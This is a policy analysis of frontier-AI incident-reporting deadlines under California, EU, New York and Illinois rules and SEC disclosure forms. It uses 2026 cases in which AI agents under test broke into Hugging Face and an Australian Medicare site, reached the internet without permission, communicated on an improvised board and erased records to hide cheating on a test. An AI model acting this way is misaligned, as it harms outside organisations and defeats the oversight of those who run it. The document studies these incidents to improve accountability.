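A cyber breach has a shorter reporting deadline than a death. A likely reason is that stolen weights or an attack on a power grid can cause more harm within days, while it can take longer to establish that a chatbot contributed to someone's death. The deadlines are based more on how quickly officials may need to act than on how bad the harm is.

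The first report states when the incident happened, who was harmed, which model was involved, the chain of events, and what the developer has done or recommends. The developer can submit its analysis of the underlying cause later. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Suppose a developer learns on 3 August that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack. Its first report is due on 8 August and the next by 5 September. If it resolves the incident on 20 September, the final report is due by 19 November. This schedule suits an investigation better than an 8-K followed by a 10-Q does, because the follow-up reports cover the incident itself.

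These reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. The Code does not require the developer to publish them. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may encourage developers to report uncertain cases instead of waiting for a lawyer's approval.

### New York's faster clock

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, which aligned much of the law with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident and the same rules for transparency reports.

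The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. This period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its formal decision, as a company might under Item 1.05.

Suppose a developer learns such facts on the morning of Monday 8 February 2027. New York would require a report by Thursday morning, 11 February. If 8 February also counted as the date of discovery in California, the report there would be due on 23 February. An 8-K with the usual deadline would be due on 12 February. Most large developers will probably have users in New York, so they are likely to plan around its deadline.

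New York also gives its regulator more control. A developer can submit internal-use summaries on an alternative schedule only if a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees, and the office can share those summaries with other government bodies.

A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information in the statement materially changes. This is the only one of these state filings that is a condition of entry, as a registration statement is for a public offering. But it identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and does not assess the model's safety.

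From 2028 the New York office will send state leaders a yearly public-safety report with anonymized information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the law. It can also act sooner under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), which lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to require a public account of an incident once it is over.

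California, New York and the EU all require incident reports from developers, but none sets a date for publishing them. The reasons for secrecy are strongest during an incident and usually weaken once the developer has fixed the problem. In securities law, the Attorney General can delay a cybersecurity 8-K only for limited periods, and AT&T's customers eventually learned what had happened after such a delay. An AI rule could require a confidential report within 72 hours and a public version within, say, 60 days, unless an official extended the delay for a stated reason.

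### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These developers must also send the emergency agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

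The important difference in Illinois SB 315 is that it requires a yearly audit by an independent third party from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

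Because it requires an audit every year, the Illinois system resembles the 10-K more than anything in California's law does. Unlike the outside review in Anthropic's policy, the audit does not depend on how dangerous a model has become or how much the company redacts. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises provisions on auditors' access and on publishing audit results, so the public should learn at least something from the audits.

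However, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as one of the developer's compliance. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with GAAP, while an AI auditor will depend heavily on a framework the developer wrote. If the developer promises in the framework to keep a risk "acceptable" without defining the word, an auditor may be able to confirm that the company held the right meetings and signed the right documents, but not that the risk is low.

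The audit would still be valuable for facts that outsiders cannot check, such as whether safeguards were running. Anthropic did not run its weapons classifiers on contractors' conversations for eleven months, and an auditor with good access might have found this earlier. But because the audit is yearly, the auditor might also have found the gap only after it had closed, so the audit cannot replace prompt incident reports.

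The table lists the main duties under the four sets of rules. In the table, "the model" means a model that the developer releases, unless the entry mentions internal use.

| Rule and report | Trigger | Deadline | What it covers | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at release | The model | Public |
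| California: safety framework | Yearly review; material change | Review at least yearly; publish a change within 30 days | A large developer's frontier models | Public |
| California: internal-use summary | Fixed schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable interval the developer chooses | Assessed risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services |
| California: incident report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | The incident | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice |
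| EU Code: Model Report | Placing a model on the market | By release; up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Usually one model; related models can share a report | AI Office; summary for the public where necessary |
| EU Code: updated Model Report | Weakened safety justification; six-month interval for the most capable models | Before a deliberate change, otherwise within a reasonable time; then five business days to send it | The model and its changed risks | AI Office; summary for the public where necessary |
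| EU Code: serious incident report | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | The incident | AI Office and national authorities |
| New York: incident report | Determination or reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | The incident | Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice |
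| New York: internal-use summary | Fixed schedule | Every three months, or another interval the regulator accepts | Assessed risks from internal use | Department of Financial Services, which can share it within government |
| New York: disclosure statement | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Before doing so; renewal every two years or after certain changes | The developer's identity, owners and contacts | Department of Financial Services |
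| Illinois: incident report | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | The incident | Emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Illinois: independent audit | Fixed schedule, from 1 January 2028 | Every year | A large developer's compliance | The law includes rules on publishing the results |

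## The agent incidents of 2026 as a test of event-driven reporting

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools. Google also confirmed an incident from one of its tests. The dates of these cases make it possible to check what the incident-reporting deadlines in securities law and in California and EU rules might have achieved.

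A developer may take time to discover an incident and more time to tell the affected organisation, and the public may not learn of it until later still. These three delays have different causes, and a reporting deadline affects some more than others.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability compromised part of its systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, though others running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

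Hugging Face noticed the attack within days and announced it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents but did not yet know which model they ran on. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

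Measured from 11 July, OpenAI took nine days to discover what its agents had done, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public a day later. But OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to the hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
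- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed what it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the July response had not known about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. It published this account and the technical report on 26 August, 37 days after identifying its agents.

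METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The independent review therefore did not cover the three earlier warnings, which matter most for judging whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

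### The Medicare files

Services Australia, a government agency, ran a public website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had assigned an internal model to research spending on medicines. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent opened non-public files behind the site, and ran commands and wrote files on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

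OpenAI discovered the breach when it reviewed old training and test activity after the Hugging Face attack. It had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in Australia's parliament. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

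The widely reported 84-day delay, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, runs from 18 June, the US date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. The delay is 83 days if both dates are Australian. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it.

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some delay was understandable because the company was reviewing a vast amount of activity. But Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its website within five days of the email, including a weekend, which suggests that OpenAI could have sent a useful warning in less than four weeks.

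### Anthropic and Google

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). As thezvi noted, Anthropic found the breaches only when it searched its records after the events at OpenAI. If that search followed OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, the earliest breach went unnoticed for at least 82 days, but Anthropic disclosed it within nine days of finding it.

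Google confirmed in September that an incident had occurred during a test in May, between 93 and 152 days earlier. The record has too little detail to show how much of the delay was due to late discovery and how much to a decision to wait.

| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to private notice | Private notice to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day for OpenAI's role; Hugging Face had already announced the attack |
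| OpenAI and Medicare | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 14 days |
| Anthropic, earliest breach | 82 to 120 days | Unclear | Unclear, but at most 9 days from discovery to public disclosure |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; 93 to 152 days from event to confirmation |

Other developers have also taken this long to disclose incidents. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had all reported similar incidents months after they happened.

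### Applying the deadlines

Suppose every one of these events had been reportable and each deadline ran from the day of discovery. For Form 8-K, this assumes that the company immediately decided the incident was material. For the EU Code, the table uses the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Incident | Assumed discovery | Form 8-K, four business days | EU Code, 5 days | SB 53, 15 days | Actual disclosure |
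|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 24 July | 25 July | 4 August | Private notice 20 July; public 21 July |
| Medicare | 12 August | 18 August | 17 August | 27 August | Private notice 10 September; public 24 September |
| Anthropic | 21 July at the earliest | 27 July | 26 July | 5 August | Public 30 July |
| Google | Unclear | Cannot calculate | Cannot calculate | Cannot calculate | Public in September |

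The deadlines would have made the most difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI told Services Australia 24 days after the EU deadline and 14 days after California's. An 8-K, which is public, would have appeared 37 days before Albanese's announcement. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was faster than any of the rules would have required.

It is less clear that any of the rules would have applied. The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident concerns a company's own systems and the information on them. If Hugging Face had been a listed company, the definition would have covered the attack on it. It would also have covered the agents gaining administrator access to a group of machines on OpenAI's research network. It would not have covered access to an Australian agency's files, however the agent reached them.

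SB 53 would probably not have covered the Medicare breach either. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deceiving the developer could apply. The agent got around blocks on a government website, which is different from deceiving OpenAI.

The Hugging Face case is a better candidate. OpenAI found that some models had tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide their cheating on a test. The law's exception for tests designed to elicit deception would probably not help OpenAI, because this test was designed to measure hacking ability. OpenAI could still argue that fooling a test's grader differs from subverting the company's controls, or that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The second argument would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot".

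The EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits both OpenAI cases more naturally. But the Code mainly covers models on the EU market, and the Medicare agent ran on an experimental internal model. The Hugging Face attack is easier to bring under the Code because GPT-5.6 Sol played a part in it. Anthropic's breaches might also qualify, depending on how serious they were. Too little is known about Google's incident to judge it under any of the rules.

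### Incidents without a release

These events happened during testing or internal use, at times unrelated to a product launch. OpenAI did not plan to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack or the one that opened the Medicare files, so neither would have had a system card. A release-time disclosure rule would not have covered either model's most serious behaviour.

Periodic reports would have covered the incidents, but late. On the invented developer's calendar, an attack on 11 July would first appear in a report in mid-November, whereas OpenAI disclosed its role in ten days. The Medicare breach fell in the second quarter, and the report for that quarter would have been due on 14 August, two days after OpenAI recorded the breach. Adding it at the last minute would have disclosed the breach almost four weeks before the actual email did, but a developer that had already finished its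 report could have waited until November.

An event notice also reaches people who can still act on it. After OpenAI's warning, the Australian government closed the Medicare portal and moved the data to more secure systems. As soon as OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the companies could compare evidence, and they found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials.

Under Form 8-K, the company that suffers an attack reports it. That worked reasonably well for Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself. Services Australia did not detect its breach, and the government's inquiry is examining why its security agencies missed it. Victims like Services Australia depend on the developer to tell them, so an AI rule has to place the duty to report on the developer whose model caused the incident.

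SB 53 and the EU Code do that, but the reports go to officials, not to the organisation that the agent entered. The Medicare case suggests that a rule should require reports to both and name a contact point that someone monitors. A developer could meet a 72-hour deadline and still leave the victim unaware if its message went to the wrong inbox.

### A voluntary system with no deadline for the hardest cases

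On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models acting against their instructions or intended goals. Any employee can flag an incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to disclose simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI set no fixed time for complex cases.

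According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, as would other incidents that affect third parties, though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of these "as soon as possible". OpenAI could therefore have a firmer deadline for reporting an agent that uploads a harmless file than for reporting one that breaks into a government website. The EU Code, by contrast, sets its shortest deadlines for the most urgent events.

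Complex incidents take longer to investigate, which is a reason to delay the full report but not the first notice. OpenAI separated the two in July, when it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after finding the connection. It explained most of the details five weeks later.

None of the six reports mentioned the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Leaving it out was probably right in this case, because Services Australia had confirmed the weakness only the day before and a public description might have helped someone else exploit it.

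Voluntary reporting also lets the developer decide what counts as a reportable incident. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that OpenAI officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI answered that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository.

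It is hard to judge from these examples how well voluntary disclosure works, because incidents become known only when a victim notices, a journalist asks, or a developer looks for them and chooses to publish. The others stay unknown, so there is no date from which to measure a delay in disclosure.

### A deadline cannot speed up discovery

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach. Almost all of the delay in Anthropic's earliest breach also came before discovery. Even notice given immediately after discovery would have left both organisations' victims exposed for weeks or months.

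Such a deadline might also discourage developers from looking for breaches. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, and each breach it found would have created a legal duty to report. A developer that kept poor logs, or never searched them, would have had nothing to report and appeared safer.

One answer is to set separate monitoring requirements and have auditors check them. Another is to require every incident report to give the dates of both the event and its discovery. If a developer repeatedly took three months to notice that its agents had left a test environment, readers would see from the dates that its monitoring was weak, even if it always reported on time.

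Starting the deadline at the event would put more pressure on developers, but it would require them to report incidents they did not yet know about. It could also punish developers for searching old records thoroughly, because the report on every old incident they found would already be overdue.

Event reports can, however, speed up discovery at other companies. The Hugging Face incident led both OpenAI and Anthropic to search their records and find older breaches. Anthropic might have started its search much later if OpenAI had kept its role secret.

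The benefit would have been greater if the earlier warnings had led to reports. If OpenAI had treated the activity of 26 May as a reportable event, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 10 June, nine days before the Medicare breach and a month before the Hugging Face attack. A report might not have stopped either incident, but someone would have had to write down that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet, and the people who resumed testing on 7 July might have seen that account.

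### Reports that turn out to be wrong

Early reports often contain errors. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that the attack on Hugging Face had involved a "pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. The update also disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack.

Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July was even less complete. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected customer data. But it recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, which was useful advice whoever the attacker was.

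More time does not guarantee accuracy either. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at least 29 days after discovery and said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). This statement listed credentials among the items the model had retrieved. Services Australia needed to know that promptly, since anyone holding working credentials may be able to return.

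In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, raised the problem of premature reports in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It argued that deadlines should allow for thorough analysis, because a short deadline that assumes the developer already knows the cause and full impact will lead to either unreliable reports or an unrealistic burden.

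The objection is strongest against a deadline for a complete report. A first notice can be limited to what happened, when, to whom, and what the recipient should do now, and the company can have a duty to correct it. Item 1.05 and the EU Code both allow companies to supply missing information later. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August that an agent had opened non-public files, even without knowing exactly what the agent had taken.

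Publishing too soon can also expose a weakness that others could exploit. OpenAI's July notice mentioned a flaw in another company's software that the vendor was still fixing. The notice left out the technical details, which seems a reasonable compromise, but once OpenAI named the product a week later, an attacker would still have learned where to look.

A private notice followed by a public one largely avoids this problem, as long as the private stage ends. In Australia it lasted 14 days, part of which was needed to confirm and fix the weakness. Ministers were not confident that they understood the agent's actions until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. But the tabled documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Officials can have their own reasons to prefer delay, so the timing of public disclosure should not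 depend on the victim's consent alone.

### Which near misses to report

OpenAI's findings in Australia include several events close to the line between an incident and a near miss. At the Medicare site, the agent retrieved non-public files. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to bypass access controls and failed, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

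The other two cases are less clear. Agents used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results from a Victorian health agency, and OpenAI could not tell whether outsiders were supposed to have that access. A model obtained settings and logs through a public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales. A rule limited to successful break-ins would clearly cover only Medicare. Including attempts would add at least one more agency.

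In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report near misses as well as actual harms. They noted that the AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harm from deployed systems. A database with that limit would have excluded most of what OpenAI saw before 11 July.

Their proposal also covers evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The hypothetical developer's June discovery about its public model would therefore be reportable even if no one had yet used the model in an attack.

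Requiring a separate report on each event flagged as serious could produce more reports than any agency could read. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks, its monitor raised about 6.3 serious flags per 10,000 tasks. At that rate, a billion agent runs would produce about 630,000 flags, though the rate in other work could be much higher or lower.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad definitions of an incident would hide the important reports, a concern the Supreme Court also raised in *TSC*. The Forum would reserve formal incident reports for events that meet specific thresholds and leave lesser events and near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that developers may otherwise share less for fear of triggering a legal duty.

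The Forum's member companies would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions. The Forum's argument about volume is still sound, but it does not justify leaving every near miss to a voluntary channel. The Forum has so far tested its information-sharing agreement only among its members. Governments, outside researchers and the owners of the systems that agents probe would learn nothing from reports shared only among those companies.

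Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report incidents and near misses to government, other participating developers and independent experts. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to take part. Commercially sensitive details about how a company builds its models would go only to government. They also recognise that officials need secure systems, technical skill and the authority to act, and that many agencies would have to build these up.

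A rule could reduce the volume of reports by treating events differently according to who they affect. A developer could report individually, within days, whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to an outsider's system or disables the controls meant to contain it. For attempts that safeguards stopped, the developer could publish counts in a periodic report, with the number of runs it checked. OpenAI's six misalignment reports lack such figures, and the company cautioned that the reports are not evidence of how often the behaviour occurs.

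Under that rule, the Medicare breach and the takeover of OpenAI's internal software service before 5 July would each have required a prompt report. The failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare would have been included in the count. The late May activity would have been reportable because agents had already got past the restrictions on their internet access, but only if the team that saw it had recognised its importance and told the staff responsible for reporting.

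## Anthropic as a listed company: investor reports beside safety reports

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. It had to describe the same behaviour to prospective investors in its S-1, which it filed publicly on 26 October. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company must now report regularly to investors, in addition to producing the safety reports that SB 53 and its own policy require.

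Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of the document to the SEC, whose staff had 147 days to review it before the public filing. The public then had 24 days to read it before trading began, while Anthropic was still revising it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amendment of 2 November added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. OpenAI published the Astra card on launch day, so readers had no time to read it before the launch.

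The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and was the largest on record, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). Risk factors take up 93 of the S-1's 335 pages (KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026)). They run to 69,800 words, which would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute.

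### One risk in three documents

Unauthorised action by models is a good risk to compare across Anthropic's documents, because it has already happened. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Agents might change code, delete data, break into computer systems or make payments before anyone could stop them.

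In its S-1, Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had hacked into third-party systems, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. One model gained administrator access, changed system settings and read a person's private information.

Companies have a legal reason to include such facts, because a warning that something "could" happen may mislead investors if it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for stating in quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed when it had already found a flaw that exposed users' private data. The same court covers California, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

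Anthropic's safety documents approach the risk differently.

| Document | What it contains on this risk | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| S-1, October 2026 | Warnings about autonomous agents; disclosure that four models hacked outside systems | People deciding whether to buy shares |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | A rating of "low" for misalignment in high-stakes settings, with an argument about hidden faults and the safeguards against them | People a catastrophe could harm, and those who act for them |
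| Test summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Scores for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, charted against other recent Claude models | Customers and researchers comparing models |

The Risk Reports give the most detail about controls. Anthropic's February report has separate sections on how it monitors staff use of its coding tool, proposed changes to its code, and security. A critic can ask whether any one of these checks worked. The S-1 has more general language, such as a warning that Anthropic cannot promise its safeguards "will prove adequate" (HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)).

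Anthropic cautions that the scores in its test summary are most useful for comparing models with each other, because it scores each behaviour even in sessions where that behaviour is unlikely to arise. A customer can use the scores to choose between two Claude models, but they do not show how often Sonnet 5.5 would mislead someone in ordinary work. Misleading behaviour is only part of the problem, because an agent can break into a system without hiding anything.

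Of the three, the S-1 had the most current record of actual incidents. The August report described Anthropic as of 15 July, before the company had found the breaches, although it took into account information that emerged after that date.

Anthropic describes the harm differently in each document because the documents have different purposes. In the S-1, it presents unauthorised actions as something that could damage its reputation, business and finances. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which governs the Risk Reports, it aims for benefits that exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large".

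Commentators disagreed about how candid the S-1 was. Nolan thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest from any company trying to go public. thezvi thought Anthropic had played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. They probably judged it by different standards, since the S-1 is extraordinary compared with the usual warnings about competition and regulation, but mild compared with the public statements of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

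Facts that please investors can also raise safety concerns. thezvi reads the S-1 as presenting automated AI research as the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company would lose to its rivals without it. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Shareholders may welcome this speedup, and it also resembles the doubling that can make an outside review compulsory under Anthropic's safety policy, though METR may not have measured quite the same thing.

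### Safety reports that shareholders can use in court

Listing has also changed the legal position of the safety documents. Rule 10b-5 applies to any public statement that investors could reasonably rely on, whether or not it appears on an SEC form. A misleading system card could therefore lead to a shareholder lawsuit. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes Anthropic's warning in the S-1 that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

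The threat of lawsuits should make the company more careful with its facts. It may also make the reports less informative, because *Macquarie* lets investors sue over misleading half-truths but not over pure silence. Anthropic's February report listed classifiers that were not running on contractors' conversations, a gap that eventually covered 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. To avoid a similar problem in the next report, a lawyer could ask staff to check the list more thoroughly or to shorten it.

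SB 53 requires some of this information, so Anthropic can't leave all of it out. But most of what made the August report valuable was voluntary, and the company now has a new reason to omit it.

### Which report comes first

Anthropic's first periodic report is the 10-K for 2026, because its amended S-1 already included the third quarter of that year and companies don't file a 10-Q for the fourth.

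Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company as a "non-accelerated filer", the category with the longest deadlines. The faster categories apply only after a year of reporting, even for a company worth $1.5 trillion. Anthropic therefore has 90 days from the end of December to file its 10-K, compared with 60 for other companies of its size. As a newly public company, it can also wait until its second annual report to include its auditor's opinion on internal financial controls.

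Anthropic's duty to file current reports began when its registration statement took effect, which had to happen before the company could sell the shares. The table shows the resulting dates, with weekend deadlines moved to Monday.

| Report | What it covers | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K | A listed event on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Anthropic's next Risk Report | Catastrophic risk from its models | Mid-February 2027, six months after the last |
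| Form 10-K | The year 2026 | 31 March 2027 |
| Form 10-Q | January to March 2027 | 17 May 2027 |
| Form 10-S, if the SEC adopts half-yearly reporting and Anthropic chooses it | January to June 2027 | 16 August 2027 |

The next Risk Report is therefore due about six weeks before the first 10-K. If something happened on 20 November that no Form 8-K item covers, Anthropic could leave it out of its SEC filings for 131 days. Investors will probably get the fourth-quarter results sooner in an earnings announcement, but the announcement doesn't have to mention how the models behaved.

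After the listing, Amodei announced in an essay of more than 4,000 words that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Form 8-K has no specific item for such a delay. A company can report one under the form's optional item for other events, but it may also tell everyone at once by another route, and an essay with wide press coverage probably does that.

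The delay mattered to investors because it could postpone revenue, and to everyone else because of the safety concerns behind it. An essay can serve both groups well if the company wants to explain itself, but it is a poor substitute for a disclosure rule if the company would rather say nothing.

Securities law sets a much shorter deadline for executives' own trades, which they must report within two business days. SB 53 allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, reported in *Form 4* (2026) that on 27 November he had used options to buy 830,000 of the company's shares and sold the same number for about $75 million. The offering terms allowed early sales by staff and executives other than the founders, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026).

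### Grave for outsiders, minor for shareholders

Suppose an Anthropic agent breaks into a regional hospital's network, the hospital has to postpone 300 operations, and two patients die. Anthropic pays $60 million to settle the claims, which is about 0.35 percent of its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and 0.004 percent of its value at the offer price. The company could reasonably conclude that the incident was immaterial unless it suggested a wider fault or new regulation.

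For a smaller developer with revenue of $500 million a quarter, the same payment would be 12 percent of quarterly revenue, and the company would almost certainly have to treat the incident as material. A test based on investors' losses therefore requires less disclosure of the same harm from a larger developer, which will often have more users.

Small probabilities widen the difference. Suppose a gap in a developer's biological weapons filters creates a one-in-100,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is ten deaths, which any safety regulator would take seriously. If the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders' expected loss is $15 million, or 0.001 percent of the company's value, even if the attack would wipe out the company.

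Some facts matter a great deal to investors but hardly at all to the public. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing power that it had to buy at short notice and at higher prices. According to finanzen.at, this was the main reason an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million. Investors need that information to value the shares, but a hospital worried about cyberattacks needs it only if the shortage of computing power led Anthropic to reduce its safety work.

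Share prices are least informative about the most extreme risk. thezvi, discussing Anthropic's bonds, observes that if the company kills everyone, its stock and its bonds perform identically. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10 percent chance of that outcome and is choosing between Anthropic shares and a government bond. Both would be worthless in that case, so the risk gives the investor no reason to prefer the bond. The share price can therefore fall because of lawsuits or lost customers but barely reflect the chance of extinction, even if every buyer has read the whole 93-page document.

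Anthropic comes close to acknowledging the gap between its own losses and everyone else's. According to Nolan, it warns in its S-1 that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear any losses beyond the company's insurance and assets.

Shareholders also have limited power to act on what they read, because Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes through a special share. Outside shareholders can sell, which lowers the share price and puts pressure on managers, but that pressure could work against safety. Legal experts told NPR that being a public company may make it harder to make decisions that hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model.

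### Building on the SEC's forms

Strauss and O'Reilly's proposal of October 2025 starts from the disclosure system that Anthropic has now joined. It has four parts:

- The SEC would issue guidance on which AI risks are material.
- Form 8-K would gain an item for AI incidents.
- The 10-K would gain a standing section on AI.
- Large private companies would take on wider disclosure duties.

Their case is largely practical. A new agency would need years to build the forms, staff and case law that the SEC's system already has. They also argue that a company competing for markets may cut safety work to grow faster, and that investors have reason to watch for this because some of the failures would cost them money.

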